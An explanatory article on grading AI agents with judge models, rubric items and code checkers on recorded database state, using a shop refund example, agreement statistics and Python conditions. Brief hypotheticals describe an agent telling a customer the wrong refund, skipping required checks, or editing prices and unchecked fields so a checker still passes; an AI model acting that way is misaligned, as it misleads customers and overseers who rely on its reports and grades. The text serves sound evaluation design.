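# Grading AI agents by checking rubric items against recorded state

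## Judge models, rubrics and the recorded state of a task

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Companies use agents to repair code, book travel, handle customer requests and operate desktop software. People cannot read every run to check whether the agent did the job properly, so evaluators mostly automate the grading. They can have a second language model grade a record of the work. Or they can specify what a correct job would leave behind, such as a refund of a certain amount in a database, and check for it with ordinary code. Many evaluations use both methods.

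### An agent at work

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop of successive decisions, and determines for itself how to accomplish its task. A tool is an external function, such as a web browser or a shop's order system. The language model cannot operate tools directly, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request with the tool's name and some arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

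Suppose a customer wants to return an item that cost $120. The shop deducts a 15% restocking fee, or $18, leaving a refund of $102. The agent must confirm that the order is eligible for return before it pays, change nothing in the shop's records beyond what the return requires, and tell the customer the amount. In a good run, the agent makes three tool calls to look up the order, check eligibility, and issue a refund of 102.00, in that order. It then writes to the customer that $102 is on its way.

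The trajectory (also called a transcript, trace or log) is the full record of such a run: the messages, the tool calls, their arguments and their results. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. In each turn *t*, the user writes a message *U*ₜ, the agent makes a series of tool steps *S*ₜ, each a call paired with its result, and the agent then sends a message *Y*ₜ. The trajectory is the sequence (*U*₁, *S*₁, *Y*₁, …, *U*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *Y*ₜ), up to the last turn. The refund above could fit into a single turn with three tool steps.

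The environment is whatever the tool calls act on, here the shop's database and the code behind its tools. Evaluators normally build a simulated one so that no real money moves. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, supplies a database that the agent can reach only through tools, a written policy, and a language model that plays the customer. Each tool is a Python function with a fixed effect on the database. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by returning an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as those that determine how many bags an airline passenger must pay for. In the refund example, suppose that the tools don't enforce the eligibility rule, so the refund tool will pay whether or not the agent has checked eligibility.

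The final state is the set of values the environment holds when the agent stops. A single named value, such as the refund amount or the order status, is a state variable. The state diff lists the values that differ between the start and the end of the run. For a correct refund, it should have two entries: a new refund of 102.00 and an order status changed from "delivered" to "returned".

An agent's account of the final state can differ from the state itself. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent could likewise write "$102" to the customer after paying out the full $120. But the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. A refund of 102.00 looks the same in the database whether the agent checked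 eligibility beforehand, afterwards or never. Skipping the check is a silent fault, a mistake in how the agent worked that leaves the required outcome intact, and a grader can find it only in the trajectory.

### Why evaluators automate the grading

Developers use judge models mainly because there are too many attempts for people to grade. When developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores every attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that several wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Testing adds more attempts to grade, since a team may want to rerun all its tasks after each change to the agent.

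The International Network's guidance gives consistency as a further reason for automatic grading, because an automatic grader can apply the same criteria to every system under test. It also warns that automating biases evaluators towards what a machine can score easily, and recommends validating automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In the refund task, for example, code can instantly confirm an amount of 102.00, but a reader has to judge whether the agent explained the fee clearly, and an evaluator in a hurry may drop that item.

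### Four grading designs

A rubric is an explicit set of criteria for grading. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how fine-grained they are and by whether they grade the final output or the process that led to it. Holistic rubrics produce a single overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. A rubric item is one requirement that the grader judges separately from the others.

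**One verdict from a judge model.** A judge model is a language model that grades another system's work, and in holistic grading it returns one verdict or score for the whole run. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as *E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*). Here *x* is the material to grade, *C* is the context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two into one input, *P* is the language model, and *E* is the evaluation it generates, which may be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. For the refund, *x* would be the trajectory and *C* might run like this:

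> Below are a shop's returns policy and the transcript of a customer-service conversation. Did the agent handle the return correctly and professionally? Answer PASS or FAIL.

A prompt like this leaves gaps that the judge model has to fill, and it may fill them differently each time. The prompt does not include the figure of $102, so the judge model has to find the price and the fee and subtract. "Correctly" does not specify whether the eligibility check must come before the payment, or whether asking the customer "was it unopened?" counts as a check. The prompt does not mention the shop's other records, and the transcript is an unreliable way to find damage to them, since a tool can change a value that does not appear in its reply. The prompt also leaves unclear whether "your refund, less the restocking fee" counts as telling the customer the amount, and how to grade a run that pays correctly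 and then says nothing to the customer.

A longer prompt could fix most of this. But the output would still be one word, and a FAIL would not show which requirement the agent missed.

**A judge model deciding each item.** The evaluator can instead split the requirement into rubric items:

1. The shop's records show a refund of $102.00 for this order.
2. The agent confirmed eligibility before it issued the refund.
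3. Nothing else in the records changed, apart from the order's status.
4. The agent told the customer that the refund is $102.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, puts each criterion to the judge model in a separate call. The judge model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a short reason, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. If the four refund items carry equal weight and the agent misses one, the run scores 3/4. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its judge model receives the trajectory, the agent's responses, the dialogue and one subgoal, and decides whether the agent achieved that subgoal. The prompt includes a hard rule that a subgoal is incomplete if it depends on a missing tool, however good the agent's answer is.

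The evaluator has now stated the requirements, but a model still makes every decision, even comparing two numbers, and applies the hard rule. A judge model that sees only the transcript should arguably answer "cannot assess" to item 3, because the transcript does not contain the database.

A model called a state parser turns the run into named state variables, and a checker, which is code with fixed rules, returns pass or fail. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and adds that, if the trip is by air, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The parser extracts five facts: there is a flight, the total is $750, the budget is $800, arrival is on 16 March and check-in is on 15 March. The run passes the budget rule, since 750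 ≤ 800. It fails the date rule, which requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival if there is a flight. A run must pass both rules, so this one fails.

In Zhou and colleagues' system, code first parses data that is already structured, such as prices and dates in tool results, and a model answers only the small questions that remain. Models also choose the facts and write the rules, which can be too loose, as in the Paris example. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts *on* the arrival day, but the rule only requires one that starts no earlier. The checker would therefore accept a booking from 17 March every time, even though it applies the rule correctly.

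For the refund, the parser might return an eligibility check at step 2, a payment of 102.00 at step 3 and an amount of 102.00 in the message to the customer, and the checker would test each against the requirement. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use part of this approach. Their environment has no real database, so a model infers a structured "proxy state" from the trajectory, but a judge model rather than code then compares that state with the expected one.

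**Code can read the state directly from the environment.** In *τ-bench*, the checker compares the final database with the single correct outcome and searches the agent's messages to the customer for required text. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, so an agent has to pass both. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and learn how much two options would save, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The refund task would require the 102.00 refund in the database and "102" in a message.

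Because this comparison covers the whole database, it also checks that the agent changed nothing else. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate apps, uses separate tests for this. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld's grading as unit tests on the state, for completion of the task and for unintended changes.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends direct checking to desktop software. Each task has an instruction, a procedure that sets up the initial state, and a set of machine-checkable criteria. When the agent stops, checker commands read the application's own databases, saved files or debugging interfaces, and the score is the fraction of checks that pass. The paper points out that a judge model working from screenshots may reward a result that looks plausible even though the underlying state is wrong.

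No model takes part in the verdict, but a person or a model decides beforehand what to check. In *OpenComputer*, a coding agent writes the inspection code. The final state also doesn't show every fault. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of policy, and still receive the full reward. A database comparison would likewise miss a refund agent skipping the eligibility check, unless the checker also reads the log of tool calls.

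| Design | What enters | What leaves | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic verdict | Trajectory and a general prompt | One verdict or score | Everything, including what the requirements are |
| Judge model per item | Trajectory and one rubric item at a time | A verdict and a reason for each item | Whether the run meets each item |
| Extraction, then a checker | Trajectory, then named state variables | Pass or fail for each rule | The facts that code cannot parse |
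| Checker on the environment | Final state, and logged actions if needed | Pass or fail for each rule | Nothing at grading time |

Evaluators can use several of these methods on one task. In a sample configuration for a refund case in Anthropic's guide, a judge model assesses empathy and clarity, a state check tests whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and another check tests whether the agent made the required tool calls, including identity verification.

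### Variation in the agent, variation in the grader, and correctness

Suppose an agent attempts the refund task ten times and the grader passes eight of the runs. The agent may have paid the wrong amount twice. It may instead have done the same thing all ten times, with the judge model giving inconsistent verdicts. Or the grader may have misread two correct runs and failed them. Any of these could produce a pass rate of 80%, though people often treat such a figure as a fact about the agent.

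Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted by researchers there to the US standards agency, defines consistency as whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs under the same conditions. Runs can differ because language models choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution. Some randomness remains even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should in theory remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) attributes what remains to the software that runs the model and to the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) writes a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, any of which may vary.

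A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same trajectory again. Measuring this requires keeping the agent's behavior fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) runs the judge model three times over one fixed set of trajectories, so any change in the score comes from the judge. It also repeats the whole test three times with a fresh agent and a fresh environment. These full repeats do not isolate the agent's variation, because a judge model grades each new run and adds any variation of its own.

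A pass rate combines the agent's errors with the judge model's. Suppose an agent handles the refund correctly in 90% of runs, and the judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, on good and bad runs alike. The expected pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An agent that succeeds in 82% of runs would have the same expected pass rate under a grader that makes no errors.

A grader can return the same verdict every time and still be wrong. If the person writing a checker forgets the restocking fee and enters 120.00 as the expected refund, the checker will consistently fail correct runs and pass runs that refund the full 120.00. The Princeton comment notes that an incorrect answer key can also make an agent look overconfident when it solved the task and was right to be confident. Rerunning the grader will not expose such errors. Finding them requires an outside reference, usually the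 verdicts of people who graded the same runs. Those people can be wrong too. If they looked only at the refund amount, they and the grader may both pass a run in which the agent never checked eligibility.

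## How repeatability and agreement are measured, and how judge models score on them

Repeatability is how consistently a grader reaches the same verdicts when it grades the same runs again. Agreement is how closely its verdicts match those of another judge model or of people. A judge model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might consistently fail every refund message that mentions the restocking fee without stating the amount, while the shop's staff would have passed half of those messages.

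### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the percentage of runs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when one grader never detects a failure. If an agent handles 90 of 100 refunds correctly and a person grades all 100 accurately, a broken grader that always returns PASS will agree with the person on 90% of runs while missing all 10 bad refunds.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

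κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For the broken grader, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

Now take two working graders who agree on 90 of 100 runs. Their kappa depends on how many runs they pass:

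| | Each grader passes 90 runs | Each grader passes 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

When most runs pass, most of the agreement comes from runs that nobody would have failed. The second grader confirms only 5 of the first grader's 10 failures in the 90-pass case, but 45 of 50 in the 50-pass case. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so it hides a difference that matters when the grader is meant to catch bad runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which one of two labels applies 95% of the time. Two graders would then agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than guessing. Some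 rubric items for agents probably have similarly uneven labels, such as a check for damage to unrelated records, which few runs cause.

When failures are rare, kappa depends on a handful of runs. If the graders in the 90-pass case had both failed three of the ten runs they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to about 0.66. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa is safer.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but counts disagreements. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, even when some verdicts are missing. Analysts can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier also use alpha to measure repeatability, treating three runs of one judge model as three graders. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael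 and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports the convention that alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and above 0.80 is good.

Studies of numerical scores often report a correlation instead. A constant offset doesn't change a correlation, so a judge that marks every essay 20 points too low still correlates perfectly with the right marks.

### Grading the same work again

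Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judge models three times each, with the same prompt and settings. One test used 761 examples from MT-Bench, in which a judge reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. The steadiest judge, Qwen3-32B, had an alpha of 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Llama 3.1's alpha was only 0.265. All three judges were steadier on SummaC, where the judge decides only whether a summary is consistent with its source article, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.79.

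Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI judges compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that question, but the rate varied widely between questions. On about three in ten questions the verdict never changed, while on one question 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one (possible because a tie was a third option). Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so this was a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between repeats, which may explain some of the changes in verdict.

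Other work from 2026 found much steadier judges:

- Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, score answers that consist of several facts, such as a list of award nominations. Code splits the answer into elements and pairs each one with its closest match in the reference answer. The judge model then decides only whether each pair states the same fact. They re-scored three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times.
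- *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tests rubric items for code changes written by software agents. GPT-5 graded 200 items five times each, half of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half by Qwen3-32B.
- *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry scripts four times, deciding 28 yes-or-no items on each, and code added up the marks.
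- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made five passes over students' chemistry answers with Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer.

| What the judge decided | Times graded | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two conversations is better (Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3-32B) | 3 | 61.3% |
| Score for a list of facts (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran) | 5 | 86.3% to 89.9% |
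| Whether a code change meets one item (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*) | 5 | 98% for Sonnet's items, 91% for Qwen's |
| Whether a chemistry answer meets one item (Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev) | 5 | About 97% |
| Whether a geometry answer meets one item (*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*) | 4 | 97.1% |
| Total mark for the geometry script (same exam) | 4 | 49.0% |

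The tasks in the table differ too much for it to rank the judges. Repeatability depends heavily on how close the calls are. Jev can answer a yes-or-no item with a probability, and 0.5 or more counts as "yes". A drop of 0.04 therefore changes the verdict if the probability starts at 0.52, but not if it starts at 0.92. On the geometry exam, where the pass mark was 20 out of 40, only 23 of the 435 scripts passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average mark was 19.88. A test made up of close calls, like Yagubyan's, will therefore make any judge look inconsistent.

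The wording of the question also matters. A judge asked "Which conversation is better?" has to weigh accuracy against style, tone and length, and may weigh them differently each time. In the geometry exam, most items about equations, coordinates or exact values had four-run unanimity of 96% or more. The two least stable items, at 88.3% and 91.5%, required the model to decide whether a student's written proof was sufficient. The software study attributes its low flip rates to the instruction that each item be atomic and self-contained. That is plausible, but the study did not test vaguer items for comparison, and the gap between the two rubric writers is based on only a few unstable items, two for one writer and nine for the other.

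Measured repeatability also depends on the scale used. An exam total depends on 28 separate decisions, and one flip is enough to change it. If each decision had a 97.1% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, about 44% of scripts (0.971²⁸) would have no changes, which is close to the observed 49.0%. The same four runs could therefore give a repeatability of 97% for items, 95% for pass or fail, or 49% for totals. Adding runs also lowers the figure. A judge that gives its usual pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time will be unanimous on 73% of items over three runs, but on only 59% over five.

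Averages also hide changes in individual verdicts. In *ListQA*, at least one answer in ten received different scores in different runs, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. That is stable enough for ranking models, but less reassuring for a developer who uses individual verdicts as training rewards or to decide which runs a person should review.

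### How much of the variation comes from sampling

Lowering a judge model's sampling temperature ought to make its verdicts steadier. The most detailed evidence comes from Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit, meaning that the hypotheses and the analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve judge models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. For the 977 Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli split the variance in the scores by source:

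| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Some judges being harsher overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing over particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge differing between repeats | 7.8% |
| Essay prompts, and judges differing over prompts | 4.5% |

Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score a subset of essays at temperature zero. Sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, and one judge's scores stopped varying entirely.

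Others have found that some variation remains at temperature zero. In Yagubyan's tests, setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Dalerci and colleagues still saw scores change at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

Turning sampling off may also lower accuracy, mainly by ruling out a majority vote over several different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude more broadly that it hurts accuracy, but their results show little loss compared with a single sampled run. On SummaC, Qwen3-32B averaged 79.4% in a single sampled run and scored 79.2% without sampling, and the other two judges also lost less than a point. A majority vote over three sampled runs scored 80.6%.

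Voting also has limits. Yagubyan estimates that a single comparison matches the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and that 11 repeats raise this to 95%. On the least stable questions, even 50 repeats fell short of 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority opinion, which may be wrong.

### Changing the judge or the prompt

In the essay audit, differences between judges mattered more than differences between repeats, and Dalerci and colleagues found the same. They compared ten repeats by one judge with single verdicts from three judges from different companies. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread between repeats. Alpha between the three judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 across five uses of the researchers' metrics. Only the factual correctness of answers to questions passed the 0.67 threshold.

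Some of this disagreement came from an ambiguous criterion, "faithfulness", which means whether a source text supports an answer. GPT-4o mini marked answers down unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted answers that followed by inference. Both are reasonable readings of the criterion. An evaluator could remove at least part of this disagreement by writing the criterion more precisely, but not by repeating the grading.

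Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts about as often as switching to another judge. Yagubyan tested two judges on ten questions with a reworded prompt that kept the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of 29 questions, which is 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. These samples are small, and both judges came from OpenAI.

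A new version of a judge model can score very differently from the old one. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that made this change between two cohorts would have seen what looked like a sharp decline in student writing.

The choice of judge seems to matter much less when the question is narrow. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked judges only whether two short phrases stated the same fact. They re-scored one model's answers with three smaller judges, the smallest with 4 billion parameters compared with the original judge's 120 billion. Scores differed from the original judge's by 0.022 to 0.024 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

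Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and three language-model judges with human labels on seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. For one set of chatbot replies, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. The researchers also looked at the errors Jev was most confident about. The language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, where independent errors would have given about 50%. People had often disagreed about these items too, which may explain some of the overlap, but voting will not correct an error that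 the judges share.

### Verdicts that the rubric's wording predicts

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge model's verdicts using only the text of the rubric items, without the answers that the judge had graded. The classifier did better than chance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for each case, and on ResearchRubrics, a similar set for research questions.

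This does not show that the judge was at fault, because some items are harder to meet than others. A classifier could learn that chatbots usually fail items that require an exact drug dose, and it would then predict even a perfect judge's verdicts quite well. In the refund example, someone who had never seen a run might guess that agents nearly always state the amount and sometimes skip the eligibility check.

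Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In one, they kept the conversation and the rubric item fixed and had a model write two answers, one that met the item and one that violated it. The verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the item. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

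Those are terrible results for a grader, and they are hard to explain by item difficulty. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a model of similar size wrote the reversed answers and items. Despite manual checks, some reversals may not have reversed anything. I would not assume that a current frontier model does as badly. The test is useful for any judge, because a judge that reacts to an item's wording and ignores the answer will give the same verdict every time, so regrading cannot expose the fault.

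### Repeatable and wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judge models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people also scored every answer, and they agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so the human reference was stable. The correlation with that reference was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. Measuring repeatability alone would have ranked Llama above Qwen, even though Llama was the less accurate judge.

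The essay audit shows the same problem with stronger models. Sunkavalli describes the 12 judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Nine of them needed only a single call to reach the usual standard of consistency, and the other three needed two. But the judges' average scores on the Portuguese essays ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlations would have missed the 219-point gap between the highest and lowest averages.

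Neither repeating the grading nor lowering the temperature removes this bias. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero moved no judge's average by more than 9 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human scores as correct. Correcting for its average harshness, using 100 essays with human scores, cut that to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

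The human scores for these essays came from online correction services, with one set of scores per essay, and they contain errors too. The English essays allow a more reliable comparison because two trained people scored each one. The averages of the two sets of human scores differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the judge models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Agreement with human verdicts is a limited measure because those verdicts can be inconsistent or wrong. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people agreed with one another with an alpha of only 0.478. Qwen3-32B's alpha with people was 0.426, which is poor by the usual thresholds but not far below the agreement between people. In the geometry exam, the four runs differed from one another by 0.58 marks out of 40 on average, and from the human marks by about 1.9. Some of the larger disagreements across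 the university's maths exams arose because examiners had occasionally clicked the wrong box and given full marks to a blank answer, and the students who benefited had not complained. Agreement can be much higher where the facts are clear. Human graders and the *ListQA* judge gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 3,313 list elements. Most of the elements were wrong, so chance agreement was about 65%, but kappa was still 0.793.

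All of these studies except the software one had judges grade essays, exam answers or chatbot replies, and the software study measured only repeatability. An agent's trajectory is often longer and mixes text with tool results, so the exact figures may not apply to grading agents.

A checker written in code returns the same result every time if it applies fixed rules to a saved copy of the final state. Its result can still change if it queries a live system or compares a date with today's. Because perfect repeatability on saved state follows from the checker's design, it is not evidence that the checker grades well, or better than a judge model would.

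The checker that wrongly expects a refund of $120.00 could have a perfect alpha and a negative kappa. Suppose the agent pays the correct refund of $102 in 90 of 100 runs and $120 in the other ten. The checker fails the 90 correct runs and passes the ten wrong ones. Its verdicts are the same on every rerun, so its alpha across reruns is 1, but it never agrees with a person who grades the refunds correctly. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so kappa is (0 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about −0.22.

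## Writing a rubric item as a condition on the final state

A checker that requires a refund of $120.00 has a single wrong number, which its author could have avoided by having the code calculate the refund from the order's price and the shop's fee. Grading by final state mostly consists of deciding which values to check, what they should be and what else has to stay the same.

### From a requirement to a condition

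A condition on the final state is a function *c*(*s*₀, *s*₁) that takes the state before the run, *s*₀, and the state after it, *s*₁, and returns true or false. It needs both states because the correct result usually depends on the starting data, and because detecting a change requires comparing the two. *Veritas* (2026) generates checkers for agent tasks in almost the same form. They take the databases from before and after the run, along with the messages, and return "True" only if the agent really completed the task.

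Suppose the $120 item belongs to order 1001, and the same customer also has order 1002. An author can write a condition on the refund in five steps.

1. Name the state variable. "The refund amount" is too loose, because a shop's database may hold thousands of refunds. "The amount of the new refund for order 1001" picks out one value.

2. Fix where and when the checker reads it. Here that is the amount column of the refunds table, after the agent has stopped, and not the agent's message to the customer. *Veritas* lets a checker refer only to fields that its author has found in the starting database, so a model writing the checker cannot rely on a plausible column name that doesn't exist.

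3. State the expected value and derive it from the starting data. The refund is 120.00 − 0.15 × 120.00 = 102.00, with the price taken from *s*₀. If the agent can edit orders, it might lower the price to $80 and refund $68, and a condition that took the price from *s*₁ would pass. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which compares the results of business workflows with approved outcomes, derives some of its expected states from the request, the starting data and separately written calculations. It does not run the environment's own tools to get them, so a bug in the refund tool would not carry over into the expected value.

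4. Set a tolerance. Order numbers and statuses should match exactly. Amounts can match to the cent, provided the policy specifies how to round. On an item priced at $119.99, the fee is $17.9985, and the refund is $101.99 if the shop rounds the fee to the nearest cent but $102.00 if it rounds the fee down.

5. Decide what a missing value means. If there is no new refund for order 1001, the condition should be false.

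Other kinds of data need other tolerances. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones and computers, converts calendar times to a set time zone before comparing them, since 14:00 in Berlin and 13:00 in London are the same moment. *MM-ToolSandBox* requires identifiers to match exactly but scores text fields with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L is reasonable for a calendar note but would be a poor choice for a sentence containing an amount, because "your refund is $120" shares three of its four words with "your refund is $102".

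*Veritas* tells its checkers to return "False" instead of crashing when a field is missing. This is right if the agent never created the record. But if a developer renames the refunds table, every run will fail, and the agent will seem to have become much worse. A prohibition such as "There is no refund for order 1002" can wrongly pass if the checker can't find the table. A checker can guard against both problems by confirming that the tables it needs exist before grading, and reporting an error if they don't.

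In the programming language Python, with money in cents, the condition on the refund might look like this:

```python
def refund_correct(before, after):
    price = before["orders"]["1001"]["price"]      # 12000
    expected = price - price * 15 // 100           # 10200
    new = [r for key, r in after["refunds"].items()
           if key not in before["refunds"]
           and r["order"] == "1001"]
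    return len(new) == 1 and new[0]["amount"] == expected
```

The function collects the refunds for order 1001 that were not there at the start. It returns true only if there is exactly one and its amount is $102.00.

### The refund conditions in full

An author might naively turn "the refund was handled correctly" into one condition: the database contains a refund of $102.00 for order 1001. That condition still passes if the agent issues the refund, marks the order as returned, and then also refunds order 1002, which the customer mentioned only in passing and whose item they want to keep. *AgentEval* (2026) opens with the same concern about whether a refund agent moved money exactly once and changed only the authorized order.

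A fuller set has three conditions:

1. There is exactly one new refund for order 1001, and its amount is $102.00.
2. The status of order 1001 has changed from "delivered" to "returned".
3. Nothing else has changed. If the checker removes from the state diff any new refunds for order 1001, that order's status and a short list of ignored fields, no entries remain.

The refund for order 1002 is an extra entry in the state diff, so the run fails condition 3. These conditions don't cover what the agent told the customer or whether it checked eligibility before it paid, which depends on the order of its actions.

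*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) borrows two terms from program specification for this division. The postcondition covers the changes the task requires (conditions 1 and 2), and the frame condition restricts all other changes (condition 3). A single frame condition can cover a database of any size, so the rubric writer does not have to foresee each kind of damage.

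Real returns involve more state than this example. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business cases, the checks for retail returns fail if the wrong item was refunded, the support ticket is duplicated or has the wrong status, or the compensation record is missing.

A frame condition can easily be too strict. Suppose the refund tool also records when it last modified the order. A correct run then has a third entry in its state diff, and condition 3 would reject the run unless the author had put that field on the ignored list. The author would notice this quickly, because every correct run would fail. Differences that appear only in some correct runs, such as an internal note that the shop's policy allows but does not require, are harder to spot.

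Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, under two settings of the random-number generator. In four cases, the printed output and the benchmark's verdict were the same under both settings, but rows in the simulated phone's database differed, including password-reset codes. Two different random codes can both be valid, so a checker that required the exact code from a reference run would reject correct work.

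If a check ignores a field, it can't catch unwanted changes to that field. This matters little for timestamps, but if the check ignored all notes in the shop's database, an agent could paste a customer's card number into one and still pass. It is safer to allow a new note on order 1001 and continue to reject changes to notes elsewhere.

### Three ways to cover the state

For the whole-database comparison in *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues specify each task's correct write actions, meaning the tool calls that change the database. The database that those actions produce is the reference. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes how a grader can make the comparison. The grader resets the database, replays the reference solution and computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any value does. The agent's final database must have the same hash.

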